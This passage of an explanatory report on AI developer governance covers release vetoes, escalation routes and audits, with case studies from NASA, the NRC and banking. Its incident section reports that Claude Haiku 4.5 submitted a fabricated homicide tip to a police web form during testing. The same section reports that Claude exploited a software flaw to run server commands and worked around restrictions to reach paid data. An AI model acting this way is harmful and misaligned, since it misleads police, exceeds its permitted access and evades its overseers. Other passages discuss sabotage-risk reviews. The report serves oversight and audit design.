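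NASA first put its chief engineer in charge of such an authority and gave named engineers, called warrant holders, control over standards in their fields. After Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, the agency rebuilt the system around its field centres. Each programme now works with engineering, safety and medical authorities who report through a separate chain of command and are not funded by the programme. This departs somewhat from the board's design, because a field centre has its own interest in keeping large programmes running.

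Under NASA's rules, a dispute between a technical authority and a programme manager moves up both chains of command and can end with the administrator. A manager who believes that waiting would harm the project may proceed in the meantime, but the next level of both chains must be told. The rules in effect allow an objection to be overruled, provided that this is recorded.

In June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight since the Columbia accident, NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still break off one part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue. O'Connor and Scolese accepted this and did not appeal because they saw the danger as mainly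 to the vehicle. NASA discussed the disagreement publicly before the launch, and Discovery returned safely.

Discovery's safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, because a bad gamble can also succeed. But everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had taken responsibility. The shuttle's later record also does not settle whether the new authority made flights safer. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but it had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and even at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights.

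Control over waivers is the part of the board's design that AI developers most obviously lack. OpenAI may have acted reasonably when it chose a narrower pause for Astra than the full halt in its framework, but the decision resembled a programme granting itself a waiver.

### Paralysis and back doors

Managers often fear that vetoes will stop a company from ever shipping anything. The fear is justified if many people hold a veto. Suppose that a launch needs every reviewer's approval, that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and that each reviewer is as accurate as the careful evaluators in the earlier invented example, who clear 95 per cent of safe models and mistakenly clear 10 per cent of dangerous ones.

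| Reviewers who must all approve | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 6 | 26% | About 1 in a million |

Adding a second reviewer catches many more dangerous models and blocks only modestly more safe ones. The next four reviewers together block another 16 or 17 of every 100 safe models to catch the one dangerous model in 100 that the first two miss. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so the extra four would catch even fewer. A developer should therefore give one or two well-resourced people the power to approve a release and let everyone else advise.

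Experience in other fields does not suggest that a single strong approver stops work. Drug manufacturers need their quality unit's approval for every batch and still ship medicines, and the space shuttle Discovery flew despite two formal objections. A deadline for the approver would prevent endless delay. If the approver misses it, the company should refer the decision to the board. Treating a missed deadline as consent would reduce the approval requirement to a veto, since a release could go ahead unless the approver objected.

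A product team might avoid whoever can block a release by describing the launch as a preview or a minor update, or by settling the matter privately before the formal meeting. The *Preparedness Framework* partly guards against this by letting the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decide whether a model needs review in unclear cases, but this helps only if someone brings the case to the group.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine containing GPT-4 in India without the approval of a joint safety board it had set up with OpenAI. The New York Times reported the test in 2024, and Microsoft at first disputed the report but later confirmed it. The board had the authority to approve releases, but Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could start the test without the board's approval.

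A developer can make it harder to bypass the approver by building the approval into its software, so that its servers cannot offer a new model to customers until the approver enters a code. OpenAI already requires several people to approve access to the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it). It could protect launches the same way, and the system would then record anyone who forced one through.

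## How a safety concern reaches senior leadership

The people who can stop a release need to hear about a danger before the launch, but the first person to notice it may be a junior tester who has never met a director. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority, under set triggers and deadlines.

Suppose a tester finds that a new model is unexpectedly good at helping people attack power stations. In routine reporting, the result appears as one line in next month's summary of test scores, which goes out whether or not anything is wrong. In escalation, the tester must tell the head of safety the same day, and the head of safety must answer by a certain date. If the tester gets nowhere and goes to a regulator or a journalist, that is whistleblowing to outsiders. It can work when escalation has failed, but it puts the tester's career at risk, and outsiders may take months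 to understand a problem that a colleague would grasp in an afternoon.

A working escalation route has six parts:

- a trigger, so that staff know which concerns they must pass on
- a named recipient with the authority to act
- a deadline for passing the concern on and another for answering it
- a second route around a manager who blocks or ignores it
- a recorded answer, with reasons
- protection from reprisal for whoever raised it

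The hardest part to get right is probably the rule for which concerns must go to senior leadership. If it covers every minor worry, executives will get so many warnings that they stop reading them. Limiting it to "serious" worries means somebody has to decide which ones are serious, and that person is often the manager who would suffer most from a delay.

### How warnings get lost

A second route to the board matters because a warning can be lost or weakened at each layer of management. Suppose a warning must pass through four layers, and each passes it on intact 80 per cent of the time. Only about 41 per cent of warnings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would then reach the board intact.

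With the addition of a separate channel that works half the time, such as a hotline to a director, about 70 per cent of warnings would arrive. A warning would be lost only if both routes failed, which would happen in 0.59 × 0.5, or about 30 per cent, of cases.

| Arrangement | Warnings that arrive |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each 80% reliable | 41% |
| Three layers, each 80% reliable | 51% |
| Four layers, each 90% reliable | 66% |
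| Four layers, each 80% reliable, plus a separate channel that works half the time | 70% |

With these invented figures, adding a mediocre second channel helps more than halving every manager's failure rate. It is probably also cheaper, since a company can set up a hotline in weeks but may need years to change how its managers behave.

Like the earlier figures for pairs of reviewers, the calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real failures are often correlated. A tester with only a vague suspicion may fail to persuade a manager and also decide not to bother a director. If every warning that gets through management would also get through the hotline, the two channels together deliver only 50 per cent of warnings, the same as the hotline alone. A second channel therefore needs different people, who respond to different incentives and accept a different kind of evidence.

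In the model, a warning also either arrives intact or is lost. In practice, a manager may pass on a weaker version, and the senior leader who receives it then believes they have heard the concern.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the final hours before launch from testimony.

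NASA approved launches through four levels. Contractors certified their own parts, and project managers at centres such as Marshall reviewed them. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, made up the top two levels.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be far below freezing overnight and about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, feared that cold, stiff rings would take too long to close the joint. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), he had seen jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.

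Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked that the company's engineers make the decision and arranged a conference call with NASA. On the call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F.

NASA's managers at Marshall reacted badly. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, objected that Thiokol was in effect inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

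Thiokol asked for five minutes of private discussion, which lasted about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad and Boisjoly brought out photographs of the blackened grease, but both gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

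At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he felt he had done all he could.

Lund testified that he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove that the joint would fail. Evaluators at an AI developer would be in the same position if managers expected them to prove that a model was dangerous. A rule requiring the product side to show that a model is safe enough would protect them, so long as nobody reversed it under pressure.

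### What the top officials never heard

After a first, shorter call that afternoon, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, advised him to alert Aldrich to the concern. Reinartz confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided against it.

Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, so they were able to reach a senior official. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that he considered the O-ring question settled at his own level because the launch would break no formal temperature rule for the joint and needed no waiver.

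William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the matter had been resolved. He knew that they had at first opposed launching below 53°F, but he did not know that nearly all of the company's engineers had opposed the launch. He did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he was not part of the chain that approved launches.

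Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director had not known about the joint's recent history either. Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of seal damage, and Mulloy had then waived it for six consecutive flights. Marshall also did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not appear in the reports on unusual events that went to Aldrich's office.

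The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Lucas and the launch director said they would have objected. Their testimony is weak evidence, since few people would say otherwise after seven deaths. But Aldrich and Moore had more authority to delay the flight than anyone on the call, and they had not spent the evening arguing with Thiokol.

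NASA required managers to report critical problems upward, but Mulloy and Reinartz could decide that a problem was no longer critical. A better rule would have required managers to report the disagreement itself. An AI developer could require staff to send the board's safety committee every written recommendation against a release, including any that its author later withdrew. The committee would then learn of a reversal like Thiokol's and could ask the engineers what had happened.

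### Diane Vaughan's explanation

The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication and pressure. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had mostly done what NASA's culture expected of them, and had not broken the rules or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. When engineers first found damage to an O-ring, they studied it and judged the risk acceptable. Each later flight that came back safely made a little more damage seem normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

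In Vaughan's account, Boisjoly lost the argument because NASA expected numbers and he had mainly photographs and experience. He admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concern. Someone also pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. Vaughan also argued that dividing work into levels and specialities can keep information from the top even when nobody is trying to hide it. Mulloy's belief that the O-rings were a matter for his own level fits this explanation well.

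The two explanations overlap. The Rogers Commission also traced how NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But Lund's testimony fits Vaughan's explanation poorly. He recalled that Marshall's managers had never before demanded proof that a booster was unsafe, and he would have had less reason to find the evening so strange if it had simply followed NASA's normal culture.

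A second route to Aldrich might have saved the crew if the managers were mainly suppressing bad news. But if Vaughan is right, Aldrich might have heard the same reassuring history, asked for the same numbers and approved the launch anyway. A developer should plan for both possibilities by creating a second route to someone who sees the original evidence and has some distance from the team's past decisions. Someone who has approved five earlier models despite a slightly worrying test result is poorly placed to judge whether the sixth is safe.

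### How the US nuclear regulator handles disagreement

Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, can formally challenge the agency's decisions by filing a differing professional opinion. They need only a considered professional judgement that differs from the agency's position, and do not have to allege misconduct or a broken rule. This makes it easier to object to a well-meaning colleague.

The NRC set out the steps in Management Directive 10.159. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally first, then submits a written statement. The director of the relevant office appoints a panel, usually of three people, to review it, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the places. The panel reports to the director, who gives the employee a written decision. An employee who still disagrees can appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's most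 senior staff member. The directive forbids retaliation.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it met the safety requirements for earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel disagreed with him, and the executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014. The reactors kept running, but senior officials had to examine Peck's argument and give him a written explanation for rejecting it, which Boisjoly and Thompson did not get.

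The procedure's main weakness is that a review takes months. That may be tolerable for a plant that will operate for decades, but it is useless for a model that launches next week. Another weakness is that the panel members work for the agency whose position they are reviewing.

A separate NRC procedure, non-concurrence, would suit an AI developer better. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can write down why, and the written objection goes with the draft to the manager who must sign it. An evaluator could attach a page to a release recommendation in the same way. This would take almost no time, and nobody along the way could shorten the objection to "some people had a concern".

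### Internal reporting at Anthropic and under California law

Anthropic has a process for staff to report possible breaches of its safety framework. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel since January 2026. This requirement applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

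| Part of the route | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible breach of the safety framework | A good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety provisions |
| Recipient | The RSO, or an executive who does not report to the RSO | The company chooses |
| Deadline | "Promptly" for investigations; quarterly updates to the board | Monthly updates to the employee; reports to officers and directors at least quarterly |
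| Second route | At least one recipient is a director if the report concerns the RSO | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
| Recorded answer | The company documents the report and its findings | The monthly updates cover the investigation and any action |
| Protection | Anonymous reports and a promise to prevent retaliation | Anonymous reports and a legal ban on retaliation |

Anthropic promises to tell its board about every report, whether or not an investigation supports it. This is a strong feature because directors can notice if managers keep dismissing complaints. Under SB 53, an officer or director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing does not receive the quarterly reports on that accusation, and so cannot use them to follow the case.

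Quarterly reporting is slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, so a concern that a tester raised at the start of that period might not have reached the directors until after the launch. Anthropic tells its board sooner if an investigation has confirmed a report and the breach involves a material safety risk, but an urgent warning that nobody has yet investigated could wait up to three months. Either company could fix this by sending directors any report about a forthcoming release within a day or two and marking it as unconfirmed.

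Anthropic's rule for complaints about the RSO is better than the one it replaced. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found that an earlier version sent such complaints to the company's president. They must now go to a board member, but the policy does not require that person to be from outside management. The board member could be the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who approves releases together with the RSO. If an employee thought both had approved a release improperly, the complaint could therefore go to Amodei himself.

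Both channels are also limited in scope. AIWI pointed out that Anthropic's published process covers only breaches of its safety framework and leaves other misconduct to separate policies. A tester who thinks the framework itself is too weak has no breach to report. SB 53's channel is for employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product software engineer who notices a problem may not qualify, though other Californian laws protect employees who report illegal conduct.

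Anonymity is difficult in a small team. If only three people ran a test, a manager who reads a complaint about it can probably guess who wrote it. A hotline run by outsiders does not help with this, because the details of the complaint identify its author. The reporter therefore also needs protection that does not depend on anonymity.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported that, a week later, the three published a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the company's Mission Advisory Council.

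OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company denied the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further detail of what the researchers had done. OpenAI added that its work required a high degree of trust.

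The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

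The public evidence does not show who is right. A developer has good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, some of which could help a thief or an attacker, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. But a company that wanted to remove inconvenient researchers could give the same explanation. An outside lawyer or a committee of non-executive directors could read the investigation file and publish a short conclusion without revealing the secrets, which would be fairer to both sides than an argument on social media.

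The researchers have an interest in saying that their dismissal frightened the colleagues who stayed, but the fear is plausible because OpenAI has not publicly explained what conduct it did and did not allow.

This kind of fear violates the independence assumption in the four-layer calculation, because an employee who is afraid of dismissal may avoid both their manager and the hotline. If fear keeps half of all concerns from being raised, the share that reaches the board falls from 70 to 35 per cent, even though the managers and the hotline work as well as before. The board would see fewer complaints and might conclude that safety had improved.

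### A false murder tip

An incident at Anthropic provides a rare dated record of how quickly a safety concern is passed on. Late in the evening of 18 July 2026, the company was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

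Anthropic did not find Claude's false homicide tip in its test logs until 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company informed the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported, and published its account two days later. The police then found the tip in their website's records. It had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

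| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the false tip to its discovery | 72 |
| From discovery to telling the police | 9 |
| From telling the police to publication | 2 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Almost nine-tenths of that delay had passed before anyone at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. Faster escalation could have saved at most nine days, and the company may have needed some of those to check what had happened and look for similar cases.

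Anthropic disclosed the tip, along with other cases, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found so far to be minimal. Some involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies, and the company notified each agency and briefed the White House. Senior people at Anthropic must therefore have known by then, but the dates do not show when the chief executive or the board first heard.

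Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its safety framework would probably not have caught the false tip to the police any sooner. The process depends on an employee noticing something, and a false tip is not obviously a breach of rules about catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation that its instructions had banned destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". A human reviewer who checked the run against those instructions might also have let it pass.

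Incidents caused by AI agents need escalation triggers that do not depend on an employee raising a concern. OpenAI's automated alerts during training runs are one example. Anthropic instead cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the tests less realistic while it lasts.

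The 72-day delay in noticing the fake tip is a stronger reason to alert a director than the tip itself, which landed in a spam folder. The same monitoring might have been just as slow to reveal an agent stealing passwords. A developer could set a limit on how long an agent's action outside the company may go unnoticed, and require staff to tell the accountable executive whenever an incident exceeds it, even if the incident did no harm.

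## Internal audit and outside auditors

Escalation rules help only with problems that someone has noticed. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip because its monitoring had missed it, and a company with weak monitoring may discover the weakness only after others do. Auditors check whether testing, monitoring and approval work as well as the company believes they do.

### Three jobs that people call an audit

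People in AI often use "audit" for any outside examination of a model. The word covers three jobs, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical test of biological knowledge.

| Job | Question | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the model do? | It solved 40 of 100 problems in planning a dangerous experiment |
| Process audit | Did the company follow its own rules? | Staff ran the test late, on an early version of the model |
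| Audit of conclusions | Does the evidence support what the company concluded? | The score cannot show that the risk is low, because the test left out the hardest steps |

Unlike an evaluation, which tests the model, internal and outside audits examine the company. A developer can pass a process audit and still misjudge how dangerous its model is, because a poor procedure can give the wrong answer even when followed exactly.

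Anthropic audited its own processes in 2024 and found four shortfalls in how it had followed its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of evaluations three days late. They had replaced some tests named in the framework without updating it, and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, they had not designed the tests to show the required safety margin. The company judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

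Anthropic then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the rule about tests and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. Each change may have been sensible, but the same company had broken the rules, judged the breaches harmless and relaxed some of the rules. An outside auditor could have told readers whether the breaches were as harmless as Anthropic thought.

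### What internal auditors do

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as a team that continuously assesses how well a company manages risk. Its head, the chief audit executive, usually reports to the board through the audit committee. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team did something similar when it reviewed the company's sabotage report in 2025, but a review by colleagues counts as internal audit only if the reviewers answer to the board.

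A chief risk officer tells the directors how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive tells them how far to trust that estimate, which may rest on a flawed method. Schuett thinks directors need this check because a head of research whose career would benefit from a launch might play down the danger.

Internal auditors also have some advantages over outsiders. They work at the company all year, so they learn habits and norms that a visitor would miss, and the company will show them secrets it would keep from an outside firm. Schuett adds that whistleblowers could go to them, which would give staff a second way to raise concerns with the company's leadership, something Thiokol's engineers lacked.

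He acknowledges that an audit team costs money, slows other people's work and is only as good as its members, and that there is little evidence of the benefits he describes. He still recommends it as one more layer of defence.

In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about 50 practices that labs might adopt, and 51 replied. In the results, published as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), 86 per cent of respondents supported internal audit teams. Respondents on average also supported a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, but they supported all 50 proposals, so the results give a company little help in deciding what to do first. The survey also took place before any developer had published a safety framework, so it recorded what experts hoped would work.

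OpenAI and Anthropic may well hire internal auditors soon, since both are heading toward stock market listings and most listed companies have them. A team set up to reassure investors would probably focus on the accounts, so the board would have to explicitly add catastrophic risk to the team's duties.

### Building the team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work auditors could do into three levels. Auditors can examine the model itself, for example by checking whether its dangerous-capability tests measure what they are supposed to measure. They can examine the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Or they can examine governance, including who approves releases and whether warnings reach the board.

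Findings about a model go out of date quickly because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, and the experts needed to check those findings are scarce. A company's governance changes more slowly and is cheaper to audit, but its paperwork can look excellent even when its technology fails. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that in 2017 had risk registers and written incident procedures but had not fixed a known software flaw, which intruders then exploited.

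An error at Anthropic shows the value of the middle level. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters against bioweapon requests were not running there. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but it changed its assessment for February from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that similar problems were now more likely to exist elsewhere. More testing of the model would not have found the gap, but an auditor who listed every way people reach the models and tried a forbidden request through each probably would have.

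In most industries, auditors look at high-risk areas about once a year, and even a "rapid" review of an urgent problem takes six to eight weeks, longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. Internal auditors at AI developers therefore cannot review every model before launch, but they could audit the release process between launches and re-examine a few past decisions to see whether the evidence had supported them. Software that checks controls continuously would be faster, but it would also need to be audited.

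A developer would also struggle to find the right people, because few auditors understand frontier models and few AI researchers know how to audit. Recruits from the company's safety staff may end up judging controls they helped to build, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. An outside firm would know how to audit but not how the company works in practice, and it might also be trying to sell the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the developer brings in specialists for particular jobs. This seems right, provided that the board, not the head of research, approves the specialists.

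Secrecy is a harder problem. Professional standards entitle internal auditors to see everything they need, which at a frontier developer could include the model's weights. Each extra person with access to the weights is another target for a thief. But the risk depends greatly on what the auditors see. Board minutes and organisation charts reveal little that an attacker could use, and auditors need them to work out who is responsible for what. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive, but without them auditors can confirm only that a procedure exists, not that anybody follows it.

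A developer can limit the time, place and amount of access to its most sensitive material. For example, OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the private reasoning of two models for a limited period and at a limited rate. If auditors still cannot see the technical evidence, they should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, because directors could easily mistake a report of no problems for a complete review.

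### Did the three lines fail the banks?

Many banks had risk managers and internal auditors before the 2008 crisis, but they did not prevent it. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the parliamentary commission behind Britain's Senior Managers Regime concluded that the three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibility had become blurred, that much of the work had become box-ticking, and that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

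In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) found similar faults. Bankers in the first line earned more by taking risks, the second line often lacked independence and expertise, and internal auditors assessed risk poorly. They proposed adding external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line.

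Banks that came through the crisis often had the same three lines, so the crisis is not a clean test of the model. Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that the banks differed in how much power their risk managers had, which fits the commission's complaint about status. The criticism therefore applies more to a company that draws the three lines on a chart but gives the second and third no power than to the three-line structure itself.

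Box-ticking is probably the bigger danger for AI developers, because their standards are vague and a missing document is much easier to spot than a bad argument. An audit team can avoid it by testing controls directly, for example by having an AI agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action on an outside website and timing how long the company takes to notice.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

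Outside auditors have a different weakness, since they are usually hired by the company they judge. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, where the law requires many polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules changed four things:

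- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers made back-checks, returning to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors working under it reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the true figure, measured independently, was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

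Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another), mainly because the worst polluters emitted less.

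The experiment shows that an auditor's report can depend heavily on who hires the auditor, though it cannot show which of the four changes mattered most because the researchers introduced them together. An AI developer that picks its own auditor, sets the fee and decides whether to renew the contract has recreated Gujarat's old system, even if the auditor has good intentions.

Developers could copy the new system by paying into a common fund and having an outside body assign auditors from an approved list. But so few organisations can do the job at present that random assignment would often pick the same one again. Back-checks are more practical. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same version of the model, as the engineers did with the smoke readings. A judgement that a risk is low is harder to back-check because there is no instrument to read, but two teams could at least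 reach their judgements separately before comparing them.

The factories also had a reason to clean up, since the regulator could punish the worst offenders. Honest reports about an AI developer will have less effect if nobody who reads them can penalize the developer.

### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in specifying how outsiders should check its conclusions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* bars a reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation.

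Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). This is a weaker safeguard than random assignment, but it stops management from hiring a friendly firm on its own. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and assess its evidence, its reasoning, and whether the company's redactions were justified. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

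The rules have a gap because Anthropic decides whether a model is capable enough to require a full review, and so helps determine whether its own judgement must be checked. The LTBT can close this gap by requesting a review, but it had not done so when Anthropic published its August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he would at least request one next time.

Anthropic has also promised a process audit, in which a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. As of the end of May 2026, the company's record of policy changes described the 2024 self-check but no completed third-party review.

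### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, has carried out the reviews that Anthropic has commissioned so far. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk of sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, but the reviewers had to take many of its statements on trust. They warned that their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

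In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions.

METR's May 2026 review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, is the clearest example of an audit of conclusions. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR, this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed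 up research before it could do all of it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The same section could easily have passed a process audit, since Anthropic had run its survey and written up the results. The episode also suggests that a correct conclusion is not enough, because if the survey had been just as reassuring about a more capable model, Anthropic might have been wrong and had no way to tell.

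METR raised a more important disagreement in its November 2026 review of the August Risk Report's section on automated research. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The terms of these reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, and these terms gave the reviewers much less freedom to publish than Anthropic's own policy describes.

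METR had much better access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study it published in November on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. However, the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to the company, the aim was to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors' work. This is a reasonable motive, since helping rivals go faster could itself be dangerous. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers still have to trust METR in much the same way that they previously had to trust Anthropic.

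In a letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's full findings on three incidents involving its models.

### Who is qualified to audit an AI developer?

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The promise comes from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments they signed in September.

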